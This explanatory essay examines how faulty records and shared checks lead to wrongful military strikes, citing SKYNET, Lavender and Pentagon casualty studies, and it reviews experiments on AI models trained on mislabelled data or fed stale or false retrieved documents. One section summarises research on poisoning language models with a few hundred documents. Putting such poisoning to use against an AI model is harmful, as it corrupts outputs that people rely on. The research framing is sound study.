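Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* describes the dispute that followed the leak. Patrick Ball, a data scientist, attacked the NSA's use of machine learning to classify people as terrorists. The journalist Martin Robbins questioned whether anyone had used the results to choose targets. According to the essay, it is much more likely that analysts and commanders weighed metadata as one of several sources, and informants make mistakes too. The ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015) includes a description of the companion slides that fits this view. It lists "analytic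 triage" after the automated search, presumably a stage in which people sorted the output.

Zaidan sued the US government, arguing that his place on the SKYNET list had put him on its "kill list" of people it may attack. In *Zaidan v. Trump* (2018), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim. She accepted for the ruling that the program had listed him, but called it speculation to conclude that he was therefore on the kill list. He had not alleged that US forces had attacked anyone on the SKYNET list. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018) states that people in an intelligence database are not necessarily on the kill list.

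The judge ruled on Zaidan's complaint without considering evidence of how the NSA used its scores, so she did not establish that the two lists were separate. The case of his co-plaintiff, Bilal Abdul Kareem, who had survived five bombings in Syria, lasted longer, but an appeals court also dismissed it (Klehm, 2021, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*).

The figure of 99,000 is therefore a good reason never to attack anyone based on such a score alone, but it is not a count of people the United States put in danger. Using the score as one source among several is safer only if the other sources are independent of it. For example, an analyst who reviews the same phone's travels and finds them suspicious adds little independent evidence.

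### Lavender and the people of Gaza

Israel's Lavender system reportedly works in a similar way. The detailed claims come from *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that +972 Magazine published jointly with its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call. Six intelligence officers spoke to Abraham, and the magazine identifies them only by initials.

According to these officers, the army gave the software data about known militants, and the software then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. GZERO Media lists location data, social media profiles and phone information among the inputs. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Somebody chooses the cut-off score for such a list, and a lower cut-off adds people whom the software rated as less likely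 to be militants.

The officers also described a labelling error in the training data. Fortune (2024) repeats their claim that the examples of militants included civil-defence workers, who put out fires and dig survivors out of rubble. A source quoted by GZERO Media said some of the data came from the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whose staff "aren't considered militants". Both accounts may describe the same people.

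Experiments with deliberately mislabelled data show that wrong labels in training examples can cause errors well beyond the people in those examples. A rescue worker wrongly labelled as a target might carry a phone from one bombed building to the next and often contact government officials. The software may then give a high score to an ambulance driver with the same habits, even though nobody ever labelled the driver.

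### One name in ten

Ynetnews reports that the army checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions, concluded that the system was 90% accurate, and approved it for extensive use. If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 names would contain about 3,700 people who were not militants.

This 10% seems to be the share of marked people who were not militants, whereas the NSA's 0.18% for SKYNET was the share of innocent phones that the detector flagged. Dividing the 3,700 by Gaza's population of about 2.3 million gives a comparable figure of roughly 0.16%, so Lavender would have wrongly marked about one civilian in 600, much the same rate as SKYNET's. That rate makes a tenth of the list wrong in Gaza, but it would make more than 99.9% of the flags wrong in Pakistan if there were 100 courier phones. The difference comes from the base rate, because militants were far more common in Gaza than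 couriers were in Pakistan.

The real share of wrong names could be higher than 10%. The sample measures only how often the checkers agreed with the software, and if they used the same loose definition of a militant, they would have counted a fireman as correctly identified. The figure also applies only to the cut-off in use when they drew the sample. An officer quoted by Ynetnews described constant pressure for more targets. If the army lowered the cut-off to produce more, the share of mistakes would probably have risen.

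The last safeguard was human review. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), which reprints part of the investigation, quotes a source who normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to confirm that the target was male. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. The check would catch the software's mistake if it had wrongly marked a woman, but not if it had wrongly marked a male rescue worker.

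The source called the human role a "rubber stamp". Such quick approval looks like automation bias, but the officers were also following army policy, which did not require them to examine the intelligence behind a name or ask why the software had picked it.

Among other Israeli systems, the Gospel proposes buildings to attack, and "Where's Daddy?" alerts officers when a man marked as a target appears to have entered his family's home. +972's sources said that the bombing could come long after the alert, and that some strikes relied on an outdated location and hit houses the man had already left. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the military's digital tools, including these two, rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

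### What the officers' word is worth

In a statement quoted in International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, the Israeli military called some of these claims baseless and said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described its software as information management tools that help analysts gather and study intelligence from various sources.

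Part of this disagreement may be about wording, since a database that ranks people for analysts to review could fit both descriptions. But the two accounts of the human check conflict. The military says analysts studied the intelligence on each person before a strike, while the officers say analysts approved names within seconds.

Six insiders are much better evidence than one, and they described work they knew at first hand. But they all spoke to the same journalist, outsiders can't question them, and Fortune could not verify what they said. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the Israeli systems. Its author had earlier expected the Gospel to play only a limited part in targeting, and writes that the reports on Lavender challenged many assumptions.

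The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* describes an order that let mid-ranking officers attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. This makes the officers' account of a hurried, permissive campaign more believable. Under such an order, one wrong name could kill a whole household. The article doesn't confirm anything about Lavender's training data or accuracy.

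The reports that Lavender scored people and that humans approved targets quickly are credible. The 90% figure is less certain because it comes from an internal test whose method nobody has published. Unlike the Kunduz inquiry, the reporting on Lavender describes general practice and does not trace any particular death to a wrong score.

### The al-Sawarka homes, 2019

The evidence is firmer for an earlier Israeli strike on a falsely labelled place. At about 12.15 a.m. on 14 November 2019, during two days of fighting with the armed group Islamic Jihad, three bombs hit the adjacent homes of two brothers on the edge of Deir al-Balah, in central Gaza. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2020) counts nine dead, five of them children. Many reports give eight because one of the brothers, Mohammed al-Sawarka, died of his injuries about a week later. No published account of the strike mentions AI.

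Human Rights Watch visited the site and interviewed ten people, including survivors, relatives, neighbours and first responders. The families lived in caravans with metal walls and a few simple rooms, and had been there for at least ten years. The organisation found three large craters and attributed them to guided bombs of at least 500 kilograms. As in Minab, the weapons seem to have hit what the attackers aimed at.

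The military's explanation changed several times:

- On the day of the strike, its Arabic-language spokesman, Avichai Adraee, announced that it had killed Rasmi Abu Malhous, the other brother, whom he called the head of an Islamic Jihad rocket unit. He posted a photograph. Islamic Jihad replied that the commander in the picture was from another town and still alive.
- The next day the military said it had attacked "terror infrastructure" and a training compound.
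- Two weeks later a spokesman said that professionals had validated the target again a few days before the attack, and that the military had not expected to hurt civilians.
- In December the military admitted that it had mistakenly categorised the homes as a "military compound". They were in fact a civilian complex "with some military activity".

Adraee's announcement was a separate label error, made after the deaths. Rasgon (2019), in *IDF official admits post alleging strike targeted terrorist may be 'imprecise'*, reports that the Israeli newspaper Haaretz found the information came from a channel on the messaging app Telegram. Defence officials told Haaretz that military intelligence knew nothing of it. If journalists had not investigated the claim, Rasmi might have been recorded as a commander and the strike as a success.

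Accounts conflict over the checks made before the strike. The Times of Israel's *IDF probing deaths of 8 family members in Gaza strike* (2019) summarises Haaretz's first report, which was based on military sources. According to that report, the army had added the site to its "target bank" months earlier, had not updated the list in recent months, and did not check again that the building was empty. But the military's own investigation, described in Ahronheim's *Israeli military says strike on Deir el-Balah compound that killed eight civilians*, found that Southern Command had approved the compound in June 2019 and that staff had vetted it several times since, most recently days before the fighting.

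The simplest explanation that fits these accounts is that the reviewers checked whether the site was still an Islamic Jihad compound but not who slept there. The military's investigators concentrated on steps that could have revealed civilian activity, which suggests that earlier reviews had missed it. If so, staff did recheck the target but kept its label, just as repeated reviews left the label on the school in Minab unchanged. The common description of the strike as an attack from a list that nobody rechecked would then be too simple. Human Rights Watch, which counted 21 civilians living there, argues that aerial surveillance or a source with local knowledge should have revealed the families.

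It is still unclear how wrong the label was. The military maintains that Islamic Jihad used the compound before and during the fighting, but has not said for what. None of the seven adults Human Rights Watch asked knew of any such activity. One relative said Mohammed belonged to Islamic Jihad, while six other people said he belonged to no armed group. Neighbours told AP that Rasmi's brother was a commander who lived in the home but was away that night. That description does not fit Mohammed, who died of his wounds.

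If the military is right about the activity, the record was partly correct, but it listed a place where families also lived only as a military site. That error was enough to make the estimate of civilian harm wrong, because planners who relied on the entry expected no civilian casualties.

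## How often wrong data leads to wrong strikes, and how it survives checks

The strikes described so far became known because something had gone visibly wrong, so they can't show how often wrong data leads to a wrong strike. That rate would be the number of strikes that resulted from an upstream data error divided by the number of targets attacked, and no public source gives it for any armed force or war. The closest available figures are counts of incidents that harmed civilians, some of them sorted by cause.

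### What the incident counts leave out

The fullest public evidence on causes comes from Pentagon files. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) analysed 1,311 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The New York Times obtained these assessments, out of at least 2,866 that exist, through information requests and lawsuits. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, meaning that a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. The newspaper also visited the sites of 60 credible incidents and about three dozen that the military had rejected or not yet assessed. In 35 of the credible cases, it found the exact point of impact and people who had been there.

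In the files, misidentification (attacking civilians in the belief that they were the enemy) played a part in 4% of cases. At the sites the newspaper visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The visited sites may not be typical, but much of the gap probably comes from how the military investigated. Its investigators went to the site in only one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. They relied mainly on aerial video, and an officer who watches the footage that misled the strike team may well reach the same conclusion.

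Khan's percentages don't separate wrong records from misread video. In one case, a coordinator watching a live feed mistook a family car in Mosul for a car bomb. In another, American forces planned a strike in advance on a "foreign fighter headquarters" in the same city. The strike killed 16 people in three civilian homes and left three Islamic State buildings down the street untouched. The second case looks like a wrong address or a label error, though Khan does not establish which.

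Other data errors are probably classified under different causes. In Hawija, Iraq, planners of a 2015 strike on a car-bomb factory listed a shed as the nearest civilian concern. Displaced families had moved into empty houses around the factory, and as many as 70 people died. A missing record was partly to blame, but Khan discusses the strike under secondary explosions because the factory's contents blew up. The Pentagon's forms have no boxes for particular causes, so even the complete set would probably not yield a figure for data errors. Some strikes also go uncounted because of faulty records. Of the reports the military deemed non-credible, it rejected more than half because its logs showed either no matching strike or too many, and Khan found many incomplete or inaccurate logs.

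Larry Lewis, of the research organisation CNA, and colleagues have reviewed about 2,000 incidents. In Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), written for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, he named misidentification as the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. CNA (2018) estimated that misidentification accounted for about half of those caused by US forces. The examples are errors of perception, in which soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men and a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant.

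A later review, *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), divides misidentification into two kinds. In a misperception, someone judges civilians to be a threat because of their appearance, their behaviour "or other information". In a misassociation, someone attaches correct information about a real enemy to the wrong people, as when a drone crew loses a fighter's car in traffic and follows a similar one. Neither category is specific to errors caused by bad records, so a school with a naval label would probably count as a misperception, along with the cases of the farmer and the girls with sickles.

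The share of one half also comes from a war in which nervous soldiers at checkpoints and on patrol caused many of the deaths. Wrong records could matter much more in a bombing campaign against fixed sites.

Lewis and Ilachinski define a rate of civilian harm as the number of strikes that harmed civilians divided by all strikes. A military force can track such rates during a war, as CNA did every month for the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, whose headquarters changed its operations in early 2011 after several of the rates got worse. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes an earlier study in which Khan and a sociologist examined 103 strikes in northern Iraq. One in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate that the Pentagon claimed. Both measures include harm from every cause, including deaths beside a target that planners had identified correctly.

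*U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), a review by the research organisation RAND that Congress ordered, examines how the Pentagon assesses and responds to civilian harm. It did not set out to count bad records. McNerney described the Pentagon's data management as "a hot mess" of spreadsheets on scattered shared drives, according to Army Times' *Pentagon's civilian casualty tracking a hot mess* (2022). The Pentagon's totals were also far too low. It reported 21 civilian casualties in Syria in 2019, while Airwars counted at least 490, according to Tritten (2022) in *Military Ordered to Overhaul Effort to Prevent Civilian Casualties After Botched Airstrikes*. RAND's separate report on the battle for Raqqa, summarised in Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022), lists a lack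 of good intelligence as a major cause of civilian harm, which could mean that records were false, out of date or missing.

These studies are not fully independent. Lewis wrote or co-wrote the CNA work and also co-wrote RAND's study. The Lawfare essay that repeats the figure of one half appears to draw on the same 2,000 incidents.

Airwars' *Civilian Casualty Archive* is much larger, with 14,130 incidents by July 2026. Users can sort them by armed force, weapon, type of site and strength of evidence, but not by why the attacker chose the target. According to Airwars, attacking forces have accepted 385 incidents as credible, rejected 2,332 and not yet assessed 8,129. The archive also has label errors. Its entry for the Minab school gives the location as "Hormozgan Province, Isfahan", but Hormozgan and Isfahan are different provinces.

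*The Sound of Explosions Did Not Stop* (2026), a report on the Iran war by Human Rights Activists in Iran with Airwars and the Center for Civilians in Conflict, names outdated or faulty intelligence as one cause of civilian harm but does not count the cases. It reports at least 130 harmful incidents in roughly the first three weeks, a period in which US forces said they had hit 8,000 targets. The ratio of the two, 1.6%, is not an error rate, because the incidents include Israeli strikes, which the target figure leaves out, and the incident count is almost certainly too low.

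Even the number of known data errors in that war is uncertain. On the same day as the Minab strike, a missile hit a sports hall beside a Revolutionary Guard base in Lamerd and killed a reported 21 civilians. The BBC found no clear damage to the base in satellite images. The attackers may have had a wrong coordinate or a wrong label, or the weapon may have missed.

### Three checks in a row

Simple arithmetic can still show which quantities matter most. The inputs in the model below are illustrative, and none comes from a military source.

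expected wrong strikes = targets × share of bad records × chance that each successive check misses

Suppose that a command plans to attack 1,000 targets and that 1% of the records describe a protected place as a military one. Three checks follow, and each misses 20% of the bad records that reach it. Ten bad records enter the process, two get past the first check, 0.4 past the second and 0.08 past the third:

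1,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08

That is about one wrong strike in every 12 or 13 campaigns of this size, which sounds reassuring. But multiplying the three figures is valid only if the checks are independent, so that a bad record which has fooled one reviewer is no more likely to fool the next. If all three reviewers read the same record and look at nothing else, each of them sees a military label and approves the target:

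1,000 × 0.01 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 10

The same number of people have signed, and the expected number of wrong strikes is 125 times higher.

Real checks probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that for one bad record in ten, a shared weakness defeats all three checks, which safety engineers call a common-cause failure. For the rest, the checks work independently. The chance that a bad record survives is then 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.008), or about 0.107, and the expected number of wrong strikes is 1.07. That is about 13 times as many as if the checks were independent for every record.

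### Records that age

The share of wrong records grows if nobody updates the files. If 2% of sites change their use each year (another illustrative figure), the share of wrong records after t years without an update is 1 − e^(−0.02t). That is about 6% after three years, 13% after seven (the reported age of the imagery in the Minab case), and 18% after ten.

Most of these changes would not endanger civilians. An army workshop that becomes an army warehouse, for example, is still a military site. If one change in ten turned a military building into a protected one, 1,000 seven-year-old records would include about 13 such buildings, slightly more than the ten in the basic model. Three independent checks would miss an average of 0.1 of these errors, while three checks that relied only on the old record would miss all 13.

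A constant rate of change is a simplification, because some sites change faster than others. An airfield may keep its function for fifty years, while a city's public buildings can change use within weeks as refugees arrive. Changes also come in clusters, because an army that leaves a depot vacates all its buildings at once. The no-strike list also goes out of date. In Belgrade, it still gave the Chinese embassy's old address.

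### More targets, the same reviewers

Target lists can grow much faster than the staff who check them. In 2015, planners of the air war in Syria said approving one target could take more than 45 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. US forces hit an average of 273 targets a day in the last two weeks before the April 2026 ceasefire with Iran, according to an analysis quoted in The Independent's *US-Iran war in numbers* (2026). Meanwhile, the number of reviewers had fallen. Lawfare reports that the Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm after 2022, and Bloomberg reports that fewer than 20 were left.

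We can add this to the model by holding the staff and the deadline fixed, so doubling the number of targets halves the time to check each one. We also assume that every minute of checking catches the same proportion of the remaining errors. If a full check misses 20% of errors, a half-length check misses about 45%, because two half-length checks in a row must together miss 20% (0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.2).

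| Targets | Time for each | Each check misses | Wrong strikes, independent checks | Wrong strikes, all checks read the same record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | full | 20% | 0.08 | 10 |
| 2,000 | half | 45% | 1.8 | 20 |
| 4,000 | a quarter | 67% | 12 | 40 |

Quadrupling the number of targets produces 150 times as many wrong strikes when the checks are independent, but only four times as many when all the checks read the same record. The increase is smaller with a shared record because reviewers who only reread a label are as likely to miss an error when they hurry as when they have more time.

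A commander facing 4,000 targets could instead have the staff check 1,000 of them fully and approve the other 3,000 unchecked, which would lead to about 30 wrong strikes. Holding off on the 3,000 until the staff had time to check them would keep the expected number of wrong strikes at 0.08, but it would also delay strikes on real military targets.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumed link between checking time and errors. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to find a recent image, a five-minute check may catch nothing. If software fetched the image in seconds, the same staff could check more targets without missing more errors. Producing targets faster is therefore not dangerous in itself, provided that checking speeds up as well.

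### Where independence fails

Two checks can unintentionally share a source. In March 2017, American forces attacked two supposed Islamic State headquarters in Tabqa, Syria, and Khan found that the intelligence on each came from a single report that was months old. One of the buildings had been on a list of restricted targets. Analysts took it off because they believed that only the Islamic State used it, the same belief that made it a target. The evidence for this belief was described in the file as "insufficient".

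One bad input can also cause errors in several judgments that seem independent. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article on international humanitarian law, points out that errors in intelligence can affect how confident a commander is about a target's identity, the estimate of civilian harm and the decision to warn people. A lawyer, a weapons specialist and an operations officer may each ask a different question and all get wrong answers because they rely on the same file.

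Software checks can also miss wrong data. Palantir has a tool that makes operators check a set of data sources for schools, hospitals and housing near a target, but the users choose the sources. If they choose lists copied from the military database, the tool will only compare the database with itself. A city's own register of schools would provide an independent check.

Checks can fail together even when their sources are separate, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose that each check misses 1% of the bad records that are easy to catch and 39% of those that are hard, and that half of the bad records are of each kind. The average miss rate is still 20%, but the expected number of wrong strikes rises from 0.08 to 0.30, almost all of them hard cases. A family sleeping indoors is hard to see from a drone, a satellite or a jet, so images from all three provide less protection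 than three checks that fail independently would.

### The inputs that nobody has measured

Outsiders know only one quantity in the model, the number of targets, and they know it only roughly. No armed force has published the share of its records that are wrong, the share of errors that each check misses or how often the checks fail together. Lewis and Ilachinski report that there is no standard process or tool for spotting changes at a site after the estimate of civilian harm, and that nobody adjusts the models behind those estimates based on what strikes actually did. After the Times' investigation, RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) criticized the Pentagon for not doing enough to learn from its failures.

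Without these figures, the model can be made to fit almost any error rate. If the checks are independent, it predicts one wrong strike in about 13,000 targets. The United States hit about that many targets in Iran before the ceasefire, and Minab is the one widely reported case of this kind. If the checks share a tenth of their failures, the model predicts about one wrong strike in 930, close to the one in 900 that the Pentagon's John Hamre reported for Kosovo. Neither match is evidence for the model, because many other combinations of inputs give the same results. The comparison also counts only the errors that came to light.

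With little effort, a military could estimate the share of its targeting records that are wrong by comparing a few hundred, drawn at random, with new images and local sources. To find out how many errors the checks miss, staff could add records with known errors to an exercise and count how many get through.

The model also leaves out valid targets that reviewers wrongly reject. If each of three independent checks wrongly rejected 5% of valid targets, the command would lose about 14% of them. Commanders notice immediately when they lose a valid target, but they may not notice when a check prevents a disaster. That may be one reason why they skip checks when they are short of time.

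### One new source or three more signatures

In the worst case above, three reviewers have read the same record and ten wrong strikes are likely. Three more approvals based on that record would leave the number at ten, but one analyst who checks a new image and catches half of the errors would cut it to five.

Even when only a tenth of the failures are shared, the new image prevents more wrong strikes than three more approvals of the same kind. The three approvals reduce the expected number of wrong strikes from 1.07 to 1.00, and no number of further approvals can bring it below one. The new image reduces it to 0.54. A new source without the shared weakness would have to catch only about 7% of the errors to match the three approvals.

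The result reverses if the existing checks really are independent, because three more checks that each miss 20% would then cut the expected number from 0.08 to less than 0.001, while the mediocre image would only halve it. A command therefore needs to trace where its current reviewers get their information before it decides whether to add approvals or sources.

In November 2016, an American task force struck a walled compound north of Raqqa after receiving a report of an explosives factory. It took white bags in the compound for ammonium nitrate, and flashes after the first strike for secondary explosions. Each observation seemed to confirm the report, but the task force had interpreted both in light of it. When the military reviewed the attack, analysts looked at images of the compound covering six months and concluded that it was more likely a cotton gin. They also found that the flashes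 were reflections from a nearby building. If analysts had looked at the longer series of images before the strike, they could have warned that the report might be wrong.

When an independent source contradicts the military record, a reviewer has a reason to look again, which more approvals of the same file would not provide. This is true even though the independent source can also be wrong. A city's register of schools may be out of date, for example, or an enemy could put up a website for a school that does not exist.

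## Experiments on AI systems given wrong training or retrieved data

An AI system that reads a target file may add new evidence, or it may only repeat what the file contains, and people may mistake that repetition for another approval. Researchers have tested how AI models handle wrong data, mostly using civilian material such as land-cover maps, medical guidance and general-knowledge questions.

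### One bus garage, two routes

Suppose engineers label satellite pictures for an image classifier using the military database in which an analyst mistakenly recorded the town bus garage as an army workshop. Of these pictures, 100 show similar buildings, with long roofs, wide doors and rows of large vehicles, and only 20 of the buildings are military. If every label is right, the classifier learns to give such buildings about a 20% chance of being military. The one wrong label raises this to about 21%, too little to change how it classifies them. But if analysts made the same mistake with 40 of the 80 civilian garages, the estimate rises to about 60%, and the classifier will probably mark a bus garage as military even in a town whose records are all correct.

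Random mistakes do less damage. If a random fifth of the 100 labels were wrong, about 32 pictures would be labeled military (16 of the 20 military buildings and 16 of the 80 civilian ones). The classifier's score would be less clear-cut, but it would still mark bus garages as civilian.

Nobody can tell from a single output which labels caused it, because all 100 pictures and many others affected the score. To find the cause, engineers would have to correct the labels they suspect, retrain the classifier and compare the results.

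Wrong data is easier to trace when a system retrieves it than when a model was trained on it. Suppose an officer asks a language model what the garage is, the system adds the database entry to the model's input, and the model answers "army vehicle workshop". If the system stores the entry's identifier with the answer, the officer can open the entry and see who wrote it and when. An engineer can also remove the entry from the input and ask again to see whether the answer changes. Without the identifier, the officer has only a confident answer and no obvious way to find its source.

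If analysts mistakenly recorded many garages as military in a database that the classifier learned from and the language model consults, both systems will probably classify the garage as military. The officer may then mistake their agreement for confirmation.

### Wrong labels in training

Even the datasets researchers use to grade AI models contain wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten popular test sets of pictures, text and sound. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, with rates ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches.

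Errors in a test set distort a model's measured accuracy but don't change the model. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduced systematic labelling mistakes more often than smaller ones, and the test counted those wrong answers as correct. An army that tests a classifier against its own database risks counting wrong identifications as correct in the same way.

The public experiments on wrong training data that come closest to targeting use satellite pictures of buildings. In *Data-Centric Benchmark for Label Noise Estimation and Ranking in Remote Sensing*, Nogueira, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) altered the building outlines that served as labels for 5,000 pictures of places in Louisiana and Germany. They moved, rotated or resized some outlines, deleted others, and added outlines of buildings that did not exist. They then trained two standard models and tested them on pictures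 with correct labels. The models' F1 score, which penalises both missed buildings and false detections, fell from about 85 out of 100 to 78.

Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, with ten datasets and about 10,000 training runs. They introduced four types of label error, each adjusted to reduce the overlap with the correct labels by the same amount. On a dataset of building footprints, the models lost an average of 11.8 points from a score of 84.2. Leaving buildings out of the labels did the most harm there, while random shifts in position did the least on all nine datasets compared. A model trained on maps that omit buildings learns to omit them too, which in a military system could lower the estimate of civilian harm.

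Saif and colleagues also trained models on real lower-quality labels, such as a coarse national map in place of a detailed one. Their scores fell by anywhere from 0.8 points for emergency flood maps to 32.4 points for automatically generated cloud outlines. The drop was generally larger where the two sets of labels disagreed more.

These experiments don't cover the error reported at Minab. Saif and colleagues did not simulate wrong categories or changes over time. Nogueira's models only had to separate buildings from everything else, so a model could trace a school's roof perfectly and still take the wrong label, "naval facility", from its data.

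### How little bad data is enough

Published results seem to conflict on how much wrong data is tolerable. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, a 2026 paper on training text classifiers, cites earlier work in which models still learned the right categories when wrong labels outnumbered correct ones, provided they had more data. This is possible when there are many categories. With ten, if only 20% of labels are correct and the errors spread evenly, each wrong category gets about 9% of the labels and the right one is still the most common. With only two categories, such as "military" and "civilian", the wrong one becomes the most common once more than half the labels are wrong.

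Other researchers found serious damage from much smaller amounts of wrong data. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that the accuracy and safety of OpenAI's GPT-4o both dropped sharply after further training on specialised data that was 10% incorrect. A medical review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, describes a test in which Alber and colleagues put misinformation into 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same. An attacker may need very little corrupted data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents compromised language models of every size they tested.

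The kind of error probably explains much of the difference. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out, as in the bus garage example, but false statements about one subject all bias the model in the same direction. The share of wrong entries in a military database therefore doesn't reliably show how much harm they would do in training. A classifier may hardly change if 1% of the entries are wrong at random, but if that 1% consists of former barracks that are now schools, it could learn to mark such schools as military.

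A system trained on correctly labelled data can also make mistakes when conditions change. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025), of the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, warn that a system trained mostly on desert pictures may struggle in a jungle. In *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, Janssens and Middeldorp (2026) imagine a radar system that performs well in tests but misses a drone with rotors because its developers trained and tested it only on fixed-wing drones. The radar's accuracy figure was correct for the drones in the test, but its buyer could not know which drones those were. Both papers rely on plausible cases rather than experiments.

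### An old document against a correct answer

Developers often use retrieval to keep a language model current, since they can't retrain it every time a fact changes. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested what happens when the retrieved document is out of date. They collected 317 questions whose correct answers had changed, covering medicine, law, software and online platforms' policies. They asked each question without a document, then with one based on an official source that had once been correct. They counted a failure only if the model answered correctly without the document and wrongly with it.

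OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly, but a single old document made it get 74 of them wrong. Four openly downloadable models had failure rates ranging from 17% to 91% when the prompt told them to follow the document. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B had both the lowest and highest rates, 17% for software and 91% for medicine.

Instructing the models to follow the document made them fail much more often. Without the instruction, a smaller Llama model failed on 30% of the medical questions and a small Qwen model, from Alibaba, on 37%. With it, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Up-to-date documents corrected at least 97% of the medical answers that the models had got wrong. The models were good at using documents, but they used valid and outdated ones alike.

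A military might reasonably tell a model to rely on official records so that stray text from the internet does not override them. But the same instruction makes the model more likely to accept an outdated record. The models in the experiment had also already answered the question correctly, an advantage that a targeting assistant might lack. For an obscure building in a provincial town, a model may have no other information to check the record against.

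### Dates and expiry dates

Ahmed and colleagues next tested whether models take account of dates. In 50 cases they kept the document and question the same and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. The document was valid on one date and outdated on the other, so the correct answer changed. Qwen2.5-72B switched answers in six of the 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in seven.

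The results were very different if the prompt specified when the old guidance stopped applying. Qwen switched in all 50 cases, and Llama in 47 or 50, depending on whether the information was in a sentence or a table. Smaller models improved much less.

Military databases could use this finding, but an entry has an expiry date only if somebody has noticed the change. The entry for a school that nobody has rechecked would not have one. A database could instead include a rule that an entry becomes invalid after a certain date unless an analyst has confirmed it. Regional commands already limit the age of the intelligence behind a target. A large model might apply such a rule well, although the experiment did not test this.

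Sorting documents by date cut failures by only 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. The gain nearly disappeared when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top. Under the US target standards, a remark carries the date somebody wrote or revised it, so a program that ranks recent entries higher could favour an old judgement that an analyst had merely reworded.

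Asking a model whether a document is outdated is also an unreliable safeguard. In a separate test, a Llama model labelled every outdated medical recommendation "superseded", but gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Models sometimes followed a document even after labelling it superseded or uncertain, so a warning on the screen doesn't prove that the model's answer took it into account.

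### Documents that are false or disagree

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, used false documents instead of old ones. They had a language model alter the documents for 2,250 questions, then gave the altered documents to Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. They also tried instructing Gemini to override the document when it conflicted with established facts, and tried a five-step procedure in which Gemini compared the document's answer with its own before deciding.

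| Type of alteration | Correct answers with the altered document | With an instruction to check for conflict | With the five-step procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped names or things | 58.4% | 79.3% | 88.0% |
| Logical contradiction | 56.0% | 75.4% | 83.2% |
| Shifted times | 68.8% | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Distracting evidence | 68.8% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| Average | 63.0% | 73.5% | 78.1% |

Checking for conflict helped most when a document contained a false name or contradicted itself. When times had been shifted, the alteration most like a stale record, the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's Claude models scored between 76% and 79% with the altered documents, and about two to five percentage points higher when they checked for conflict. Their lead over Gemini may be partly due to Gemini having written the false documents.

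A useful assistant would point out when retrieved documents contradict each other. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, found that Gemini-3.5-Flash could tell whether a set of documents both supported and contradicted a claim with about 93% accuracy. But when they gave three other models, GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B, documents that disagreed on 100 contentious questions, about half of the claims in the models' answers were supported by at least one document and contradicted by another. Instructions to write a balanced answer changed this share by less than two percentage points, and one of them made Qwen's answers slightly worse.

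An officer might therefore get better results by asking for contradictions first and a summary afterwards, but somebody would still have to decide which document to believe. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that language models struggled to identify the more reliable of two conflicting sources, and that their accuracy fell steeply as a result.

### Summaries passed from one agent to another

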